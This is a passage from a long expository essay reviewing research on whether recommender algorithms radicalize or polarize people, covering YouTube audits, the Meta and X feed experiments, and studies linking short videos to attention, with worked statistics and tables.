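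Chen and colleagues closed part of this gap with a browser extension that recorded what 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020, along with the recommendations on each video page. They counted a rabbit hole only if a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and was not subscribed to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. Most viewing of extreme material came from a few people who had sought it out, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

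Among 100 million viewers, 3% would be three million people in about five months, although a single visit doesn't mean that a viewer was converted. Chen and colleagues also warn that the people most likely to follow such recommendations may have done so before 2019 and already subscribed, in which case the study attributes to viewers' own preferences subscriptions that the old recommender led to. The participants' hostility towards women predicted how much extreme content they watched, but the survey that measured it dates from late 2018, so it can't show what they believed before they used YouTube.

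### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined browsing records with automated accounts. They took the histories of 125 real people, mostly heavy viewers of far-right videos, and had four logged-in accounts replay the first 60 videos of each. One account then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others followed only recommendations: the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The measure was a simple difference:

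preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

If the videos a person watched average 0.20 on a left-to-right scale and the recommended ones average 0.12, the difference is 0.08, and the person would have watched less partisan content by relying on the recommender. The difference was positive for all three kinds of recommendation and largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

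This is the best evidence that the recommender of the early 2020s did not push people further than they would have gone on their own. The logged-in design matters because the team's tests showed that recommendations related differently to viewing history in logged-out browsers. But the comparison starts at the 61st video, so if years of recommendations had already taught someone to like far-right channels, the method would count that taste as the person's own.

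Liu and colleagues ran four randomized experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. Unlike the methods above, these experiments measured beliefs. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to four times. For some participants, two of the recommendations agreed with the previous video and two opposed it. For others, three agreed and one opposed it.

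The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The largest clear effect was 0.05, among moderates who began with a conservative video about the minimum wage. That is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every five-point question. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed people fixed sequences of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed the same.

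Liu and colleagues deliberately made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, to partly compensate for no longer being able to test the old system. But the average participant watched for only 23 minutes, and for ethical reasons the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines. The experiments make quick mass persuasion unlikely, but they can't rule out slow change over years or large effects on a few susceptible people.

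### Two readings and a missing version

There is a strong case that critics overstated the scale of the harm. Tufekci wrote of billions of people, yet the far-right audience in the browsing panel did not grow between 2016 and 2019, and the old recommender was running for three of those four years. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* cites two political scientists, Munger and Phillips, who mocked the "Zombie Bite" theory of radicalization, in which a video infects a moderate viewer. They argued that YouTube served an audience that already held radical views.

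The other reading is that the harm was real and YouTube reduced it. This fits the company's own figures, the migration of commenters, and Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) of earlier studies, which concluded that the recommender could lead people to problematic content. The browsing panel is weak evidence against a modest effect of this kind. Its far-right audience was at most about 155 people in any month, and its records begin four years after the switch to watch time, so they don't cover any growth between 2012 and 2015.

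The two readings are compatible if the old recommender drew only a small number of people towards extreme channels. This explanation fits the evidence best, but nobody can test it now. The table shows the gap.

| Evidence | Period | Recommendations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, comments | Up to 2018 | None |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing panel | 2016 to 2019 | None |
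| Ribeiro and colleagues, link map | May to July 2019 | Not personalized |
| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Those shown to real viewers |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, replayed histories | Early 2023 | Those shown to automated accounts |

Studies of viewers before 2019 have no record of what YouTube recommended to them, and the study that saved real viewers' recommendations began later. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that testing the old recommender would mean recreating YouTube as it was, which to their knowledge is impossible. Experiments that take the supply of videos as given would also not detect whether the watch-time objective encouraged creators to make more extreme videos, as Facebook's ranking apparently did with political parties. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) studies both what channels produce and what viewers watch.

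Research has not caught up since. YouTube said in January 2019 that it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year alone. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of its news recommendations during the French presidential campaign of 2022, appeared more than four years after the vote. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) still relies on logged-out accounts, and its researchers noticed that the homepage now shows no recommendations until a visitor has watched at least one video. Findings about such a product describe a version that may no longer exist. (Companies also replace language models while long studies of them are under way.)

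YouTube's record does not fit the argument from recommender systems neatly, because the company corrected its system under public pressure, before anyone outside had measured the harm. People inside may have known more. In a preprint, Haroon and colleagues relay a former employee's account that the recommender promoted problematic videos because they were engaging, and that the company rebuffed internal attempts to fix this. The correction also removed the system that researchers needed to study. YouTube could have preserved the comparison by keeping a holdout group on the old ranking and opening it to outside researchers, but some people would then have continued to see the recommendations that the company had decided to withdraw.

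## Feed experiments on Facebook and X: why switching an algorithm off may not show what it did

Researchers studying YouTube could not give a random group of its users a different recommender, but in autumn 2020 Meta let researchers do this with Facebook and Instagram users who volunteered. Three years later, another team paid X users to change a setting in the app. These experiments are the best evidence on whether ranking affects political attitudes, and most show little or no effect. But most of them took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. The X experiment suggests that switching an algorithm on can have effects that switching it off does not undo.

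### Three changes to people's feeds

Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side of the Meta project. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), the academics chose the research questions, and Meta could reject one only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. Meta could not suppress a result. The academics took no money from the company and registered their analysis plans before they had the data, so they could not pick the most striking outcomes afterwards. Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, as quoted in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

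*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of users had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while a comparison group kept the normal ranking. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

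People given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. (Meta counted a source as untrustworthy if its outside fact-checkers had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice.) But after three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in affective polarization, division over political issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

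Another trial removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds for three months. Time on the site fell by about 5%, according to Iyer's figures. Participants saw less political news and knew less about recent events, but their polarization did not change detectably.

The third trial dealt with echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. On a typical day, people in the comparison group saw 143 such posts out of 267, and people in the treated group saw 92 out of 255. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than posts from the other side did. The change had no detectable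 effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, nor in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups.

This trial could have detected quite small effects. The formula in the first section implies that two groups of about 11,700 people can reveal an effect of 0.037 SD. Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.019 SD on affective polarization in their sample because they adjusted for what they knew about participants beforehand. This adjustment removes many of the differences between people that have nothing to do with the feed. They claim more cautiously that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures for Facebook's users in general.

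The researchers suggest two reasons for these results. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people also hear about politics from television, friends and family, so even a large change to the feed only slightly changes what they hear. People also seldom change their minds in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

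A deactivation experiment goes further by paying randomly chosen people to stop using a platform for a while. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had each spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before election day. The others got $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks, so the comparison measures the effect of about five weeks of absence.

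People who left Facebook scored 0.17 SD lower on an index of political participation, and people who left Instagram scored 0.09 SD lower, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They voted as often as the comparison group, to within about 1.6 percentage points. Leaving Facebook also lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.10 SD, although they may have become slightly better at recognizing false stories. The researchers detected no effect on people's division over issues or on their belief that the election was legitimate, and could rule out effects above 0.04 SD.

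The effect of leaving Facebook on voting is harder to classify. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, which is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1.5% of the time, which would normally count as statistically significant. But testing 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level produces one false positive on average, even if none of the effects is real. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, the result fell just short of their threshold.

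The effect on affective polarization also missed the threshold. The estimated reductions were 0.031 SD for Facebook and 0.030 SD for Instagram, which the paper's summary describes as close to zero. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the Facebook figure is right, five weeks off Facebook reversed about a year and a half of that growth, so "close to zero" may understate the effect.

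### Results up to six years later

The first papers appeared in July 2023, two years and seven months after the trials ended. A year later, Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* noted that only one more of the 16 promised papers had come out. Another, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* by Appel, Kim and colleagues, appeared in April 2026. The table lists the project's experiments. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes the one that removed political advertisements.

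| Change for the treated users | Length | First published | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Three months | July 2023 | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Three months | July 2023 | None detected |
| A third less from like-minded sources | Three months | July 2023 | None detected |
| No Facebook or no Instagram | Six weeks | May 2024 | Near zero, with a possible effect on votes |
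| No political advertisements | Six weeks | 2025 | None detected |
| About 70% less from untrustworthy sources | Three months | July 2026 | None detected |

The last trial in the table, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), addressed misinformation by cutting people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. None of the attitudes and beliefs it measured changed detectably, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

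Most users had little untrustworthy content in their feeds to remove. In University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the trial removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The median user got 1.1% of their feed from untrustworthy sources, while 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from those sources. Rizoiu also objects that the trial counted a source as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had caught it at least twice. Researchers have estimated that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that nobody flagged had 46 times the total impact of the posts fact-checkers caught.

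Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-wrote the paper, explains the lack of effect even on heavily exposed people by saying, in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, that people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may look for material that supports them. This is plausible, but, as with YouTube's far-right viewers, earlier years on the platform may have helped form those views.

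The intervention also became obsolete, because it depended on the fact-checkers' verdicts and Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The results came 15 months too late to inform that decision, and nobody can now repeat the trial there to see whether they still hold.

### A comparison feed that changed during the trial

Meta also changed the ranking while the trials were running. After the election on 3 November 2020 it introduced temporary emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 of these changes and point out that Guess and colleagues did not report them. People in the chronological trial's comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual for part of the trial.

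This matters most for the chronological trial's finding that the ranked feed contained a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Readers could take this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to track views of news articles over about a year, and found that the untrustworthy share of those views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes.

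By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could have widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the feeds from 22% to 41%. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share during the trial was about 59. If the changes had lowered that figure by 24%, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, under ordinary ranking. This probably overstates the effect of the changes, because they covered only about the last seven of the trial's thirteen weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

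Guess and colleagues acknowledged that the results might have been different with another alternative to the standard ranking. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the standard ranking changed during the trial. The journal's editors responded to the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a published letter would provide.

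The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less. If removing 70% of untrustworthy content did not measurably change anyone's beliefs, a temporary cut of 24% probably didn't either. But that trial also ran during the emergency period, so it measured the effect of removing more untrustworthy content from a feed that already had less of it than usual. The 63 measures may also have changed more than the amount of untrustworthy news. The public does not know when most of them took effect or what each one did. The company could change the product during the study without telling anyone, even though the researchers had to register their plans in advance.

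### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

All the Meta trials removed or reduced something. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce exposure to like-minded sources for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing it might have had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Testing that asymmetry requires people who are not already using the algorithm.

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. At the start, about three quarters were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the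 end.

This amounts to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed gives the effect of switching it on. Among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, the same comparison gives the effect of switching it off. The results below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
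|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. About 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed rejected the investigations into Trump on every ground the survey offered, compared with 25% of those who switched to the algorithm. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

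If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index of opinions should have moved by about −0.12 SD. It moved by +0.02 SD, with a margin of error of less than 0.05 either way, so a full reversal is very unlikely. The estimate for switching on is less precise because fewer people started on the chronological feed, and the effect could be from 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

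### Accounts that stay after the algorithm has gone

Gauthier and colleagues also looked for a reason the effect might last. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organizations accounted for 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27%, compared with 22%.

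People then began to follow some of the accounts the algorithm had shown them. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithmic one followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was largest for conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow such accounts in noticeable numbers.

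A hypothetical example shows how this could hide an algorithm's influence. A user follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. Five belong to activists, so activists write 10% of her chronological feed. She switches to the algorithmic feed, where activists write 20% of the posts, and follows five more activists she finds there. When she switches back, ten of her 55 accounts belong to activists, and they write about 18% of her feed. A researcher who studied only the switch back would measure a fall of about two percentage points, although switching the algorithm on had raised the share by ten.

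The researchers found signs of this in the real feeds. They compared the chronological feeds that both groups had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. People who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched to it. There was no such difference before the experiment. Because both feeds were chronological, the difference must come mainly from the accounts people followed. But these figures come from the small group who ran the extension.

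Solomon Messing of New York University wrote in a letter about the Meta studies that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize the networks people form there. A chronological feed built from such a network would still reflect past recommendations.

This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, but there are other possible explanations. People who choose a chronological feed may have other traits that change how they react to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The platforms also differ. In 2023, X showed more conservative content to people on both political sides, whereas an algorithm that favoured each user's own side might not move average opinion in one direction.

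Followed accounts also cannot explain every null result. Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving a platform should have more political effect than switching off its algorithm, because leaving also removes the followed accounts. They cite a 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment that reduced polarization. But a much larger one in 2020 removed those accounts for five weeks and hardly changed people's opinions on issues. Perhaps opinions last after the posts that shaped them are gone. The X experiment can't settle this, because it never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

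### Reordering hostile posts

In the X experiment, neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed affective polarization. Another independent team, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), did change it by reordering posts according to their content. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, they built a browser extension that rearranged a person's X feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

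The team ran two trials with 1,256 people in summer 2024. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each trial lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of growth in American polarization, but both estimates have wide margins of error that nearly include zero.

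Most participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but these feelings had faded by the final survey. That survey took place a day after the trial, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

This result is compatible with the findings of Guess and colleagues, although one expert, in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, treats it as a direct challenge to them. The two studies tested different changes to the feed. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps hostile posts from accounts the user follows, while the extension pushed down hostile posts whoever had written them. Piccardi and colleagues therefore show that the content of a feed can affect hostility between parties, but not that X's algorithm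 makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues found no such difference.

A larger experiment suggests that reordering has a real but small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the normal ranking with five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, one added reliable news, and others selected political posts that would surprise or appeal to both parties. The trial included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. People who saw them spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported somewhat fewer positive experiences.

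This result is statistically significant, yet slightly smaller than the reduction of 0.031 SD that Allcott and colleagues did not count as an effect. The two teams used different questions and thresholds, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But someone who read only the conclusions, "no effect" and "an effect", would think the results conflicted. The estimates suggest that changing what one person sees for weeks or months may lower affective polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

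The results of these independent experiments also came out sooner than the Meta project's. Piccardi and colleagues posted theirs about three months after their trial, and Stray and colleagues took about a year. However, the extensions worked only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media on their phones.

### What no experiment on individual users can measure

Like A/B tests, all these experiments miss network-wide effects. Even people with a chronological feed on Facebook saw posts from friends who still had algorithmic feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes randomized trials as poorly suited to studying polarization across a whole society.

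Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten years of ranked feeds have raised affective polarization in a country by 0.20 SD. Of this, 0.03 SD comes from the posts people see in any one season. Another 0.07 SD comes from opinions they formed earlier and accounts they already follow. The remaining 0.10 SD comes from politicians and media who became harsher because harsh posts spread further. If researchers switch off the algorithm for 10,000 people for three months, they can expect to find an effect of at most 0.03 SD, because the participants keep their opinions and their accounts, and they still read the same politicians as everyone else.

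The experiment would have the same result whether or not the two larger parts existed. The null results therefore neither rule out long-run harm from the algorithms nor provide evidence of it. Evidence for a large hidden effect has to come from elsewhere, such as the European parties' accounts of how they adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking.

Some evidence suggests that these experiments miss only a modest part of the algorithms' effect. Affective polarization in the United States was already growing in 1978, decades before social media companies adopted recommender systems, so much of it must have other causes. If years of use had made people resistant to a change in their feed, new users should have reacted more strongly than long-time users. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. But that comparison is weak because few Americans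 were new to Facebook in 2020. The researchers call for longer experiments and experiments on new users.

Stray and colleagues expect better ranking to have a larger effect if a platform changes the feed for everyone than if it changes the feed for only some users, because users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Nobody has tested this. A platform could come closer to a test by changing the feed for entire countries or regions and comparing them, but there are far fewer of these than there are users, and an election or a scandal in one of them could easily hide an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

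Effects that outlast the algorithm also make trial and error harder, even when they are measured well. Engineers who undo a faulty change usually expect the fault to disappear with it. X could restore a chronological feed for everyone in a day, but people would keep following the accounts they had followed because of the algorithm until they unfollowed them.

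## Short videos and attention: a suspected harm with no baseline

Surveys have tracked affective polarization in the United States since 1978, so researchers could compare the results of the feed experiments with a long trend. Researchers who study short videos mostly lack such a record for attention. TikTok launched worldwide in 2018, and Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts followed in 2020. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of short videos and young people published since 2015, and all 42 that met its criteria appeared in 2021 or later. By 2022, millions of American children under 13 were already using these apps.

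The apps play one brief video after another, chosen by how the viewer is predicted to respond, with no natural place to stop. Critics suspect that people who get used to something new every few seconds find it harder to stay with a book or a lesson. Whether they are right depends partly on what "attention" means.

### Four things called attention

Psychologists measure sustained attention with dull laboratory tasks. In one, a person watches a stream of pictures for about five minutes and presses a key for every city, but not for the one picture in ten that shows a mountain. Psychologists measure self-reported distractibility with questionnaires about how often people lose focus or act "on automatic", and symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with rating scales, which parents usually complete for children. They also measure how long people stay on one thing on a screen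 before switching to another. Someone who keeps getting messages at work may switch every minute there and still do well on the laboratory task in a quiet room.

The best-known figures on attention over time measure how long people stay on one task before switching. Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, found that this averaged two and a half minutes in 2003, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in 2016, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kids Head Back to School as Research Shows Attention Spans Are Shrinking* (2026). This decline came before TikTok's worldwide launch, so TikTok can't explain it. It also makes later figures hard to interpret. The average fell by 37% between 2012 and 2016. If it had fallen by the same proportion again, it would have reached about 30 seconds by 2020 even if short videos had no effect.

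ADHD diagnoses have also risen over the past 15 years in Sweden and elsewhere, but diagnoses can rise because more families seek them. *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking* (Blanchard, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 49% of people thought their attention span was shorter than it used to be and 25% thought it was not. Such a survey relies on people's memories of their earlier attention spans instead of measuring them at two points in time.

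Mark told The Independent that objective measures reliably show a decline in attention spans over 20 years, while Blanchard writes that attention researchers don't think attention is in decline. Both could be right if people switch their attention more often but can concentrate as well as before. None of the 42 studies compared how similar people did on the same laboratory test before and after the apps arrived, which researchers would need to do to show that short videos had reduced people's ability to concentrate.

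### Comparing heavy and light viewers

Most researchers have instead compared people who watch a lot with people who watch little. The largest summary, *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 71 studies of 98,299 people. According to Silicon Canals, heavier use correlated moderately with poorer cognition overall, and the links were strongest for attention and self-control. Mathur reports in the newspaper Business Standard that the cognitive result comes from only 14 of the studies.

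By a common convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3. If viewing and attention both follow bell curves and correlate at that level, about 60% of the heavier-viewing half of the population has below-average attention, compared with 40% of the lighter-viewing half. That difference is noticeable, but it would also appear if inattentive people simply preferred short videos. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right, and researchers have fitted both to such surveys. Ebster and colleagues describe one study of Chinese students that modeled short-video addiction as a cause of weaker attentional control, and another that modeled inattention as leading to boredom and boredom as leading to compulsive viewing.

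The measurements are also weak. In the same review, 88% of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they observed people only once, and none used phone or app records to check how much people watched. Definitions of excessive use ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. Ebster and colleagues rated their confidence in every study as low or very low.

One of the few laboratory studies in the review compared 14 heavy viewers of short videos with 15 regular viewers, all Austrian students, and found that the heavy viewers' brains responded less strongly to rare pictures. By the formula in the first section, groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, which is several times larger than any effect in the feed experiments. If the true difference is smaller, a significant result from this study probably exaggerates it.

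Surveys from 2026 have the same weakness. *Association between short-form video media use* (Aroonkamonsri, 2026) studied 214 Thai children aged three to five, who watched short videos for an average of 1.6 hours a day. Those who watched more had more symptoms, especially of inattention. But the same caregivers estimated the viewing time and rated the behaviour, and some of the children came from a child psychiatry clinic. The symptoms could also increase viewing, since a parent may well hand a restless child a phone to calm them.

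Researchers also disagree about what to count as exposure. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* surveyed medical students and found that those who opened short videos more often had lower attention control, but those who watched for longer did not. This could be because interruptions harm attention, or because distractible people reach for their phones more often.

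### Following children for several years

Cohort studies, which follow the same people over time, can show whether heavy use or inattention came first. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) describes a study that followed 8,324 American children from about age 10 to 14. The children reported their screen time and their parents rated their symptoms. Children who spent a lot of time on social media gradually became more inattentive, while those who watched television and videos or played games did not. Children who were already inattentive did not go on to use social media more, which counts against the idea that inattention came first. The effect was small for each child.

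This is better evidence than the surveys provide, but it concerns social media in general. The researchers counted TikTok as social media and YouTube as television and video, as they explain in PsyPost's *Social media, not gaming, tied to rising attention problems in teens*. The study therefore can't separate short videos from messaging or from longer videos. One of the researchers, Torkel Klingberg, suspects that messages and notifications cause the distraction, and that even wondering whether a message has arrived can distract someone.

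A larger analysis from July 2026 found that problematic social media use and ADHD symptoms may influence each other. Jason Nagata and colleagues used five annual assessments of 11,286 adolescents, according to Psychiatric News' *Problematic Social Media Use Associated With ADHD*. Problematic use means losing control over how much one uses social media. Among adolescents aged 14 to 16, when problematic use increased, parents reported more ADHD symptoms a year later. Between ages 14 and 15, more symptoms also predicted more problematic use the following year.

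HealthDay's *Problematic social media use linked to worsening of ADHD symptoms* gives the first effect as β = 0.08. If the researchers used standardized units, as is usual, a rise of one SD in an adolescent's problematic use preceded a rise of 0.08 SD in symptoms. But the link disappeared when the researchers used the adolescents' own reports of their symptoms. Parents who worry about a teenager's phone use may be quicker to notice signs of inattention. The two questionnaires also overlap, because difficulty controlling one's behaviour is part of both problematic use and ADHD.

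*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 studies that followed children over time. It linked social media to slightly lower academic achievement (r = −0.07), which amounts to about 0.5% of the differences between children. The association it reports with attention is for video games, and children who played more had slightly higher attention scores (r = 0.10).

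Only about a fifth of the effects in this analysis were adjusted for children's starting scores. Without that adjustment, a child who is inattentive at 10, uses a lot of social media at 12 and is still inattentive at 14 looks like a case of social media leading to inattention. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media.

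### Two weeks without mobile internet

Randomized trials avoid the problem that people who choose to watch short videos may already differ from those who don't. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, whose average age was 32. All agreed to install an app that would block internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop or tablet. One randomly chosen group started immediately, and the other served as a comparison group for two weeks before starting its own block.

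In the first group, average phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, and scores on the city-and-mountain task rose from 2.75 to 2.91. The waiting group's scores hardly changed at first, going from 2.85 to 2.81, then rose to 3.00 after its own two weeks of blocking. Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, because the waiting group had already repeated the test without improving.

Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to reversing ten years of age-related decline, or to a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. A rough calculation from their published margins of error gives an effect of about 0.2 SD, which is small by the usual convention but several times larger than the effects on polarization in the feed experiments.

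This result calls for caution, partly because only 119 people, about a quarter, kept the block active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis still included people who broke the block, which probably made the effect look smaller. It had attention scores for only 244 of the 467 participants, and those who stayed in the study had better attention at the start than those who dropped out. Most participants also wanted to use their phones less and knew what the study was about, so some may have tried harder on the test after two weeks of effort.

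The questionnaire results show how much expectations can matter. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first group's self-reported lapses of attention fell from 3.50 to 2.68. The waiting group's fell about a quarter as much, from 3.55 to 3.33, although nothing had changed on their phones and their laboratory scores did not improve.

The trial also did not test short videos separately, because it blocked email, news, games, messaging apps and every social media feed on the phone at once. Participants slept slightly more, felt more in control of themselves and spent more time offline. These changes helped explain the improvement in their well-being, but not the improvement in their attention, which might have come from fewer notifications, less scrolling or something else. Measuring how much the feed contributed would require a trial that blocked only recommended videos.

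An improvement within two weeks suggests that at least part of the effect is reversible. But a 32-year-old participant was already in their twenties when TikTok launched, so the result may not apply to someone who has watched short videos since age six. Brief-exposure experiments have a similar limit. *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking* describes one in which people who had just watched TikTok paid less attention to a news article. Blanchard accepts that fast videos may briefly leave people poorly adjusted to slow reading, but points out that this isn't evidence of lasting damage.

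### Why later studies cannot replace the baseline

Even a trial that isolated the feed perfectly would measure only what happens when people stop watching now. The total effect of short videos is the difference between how well people concentrate today and how well they would concentrate if the videos had never become popular, and researchers can't observe that difference directly.

Two hypothetical histories show the problem. In both, half the population becomes light viewers and half becomes heavy viewers, and everyone takes the same attention test before and after the apps arrive.

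| Average score | If the apps did harm | If the apps did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Future light viewers, before | 100 | 96 |
| Future heavy viewers, before | 100 | 94 |
| Light viewers, after | 96 | 96 |
| Heavy viewers, after | 94 | 94 |
| Average effect of the apps | −5 | 0 |

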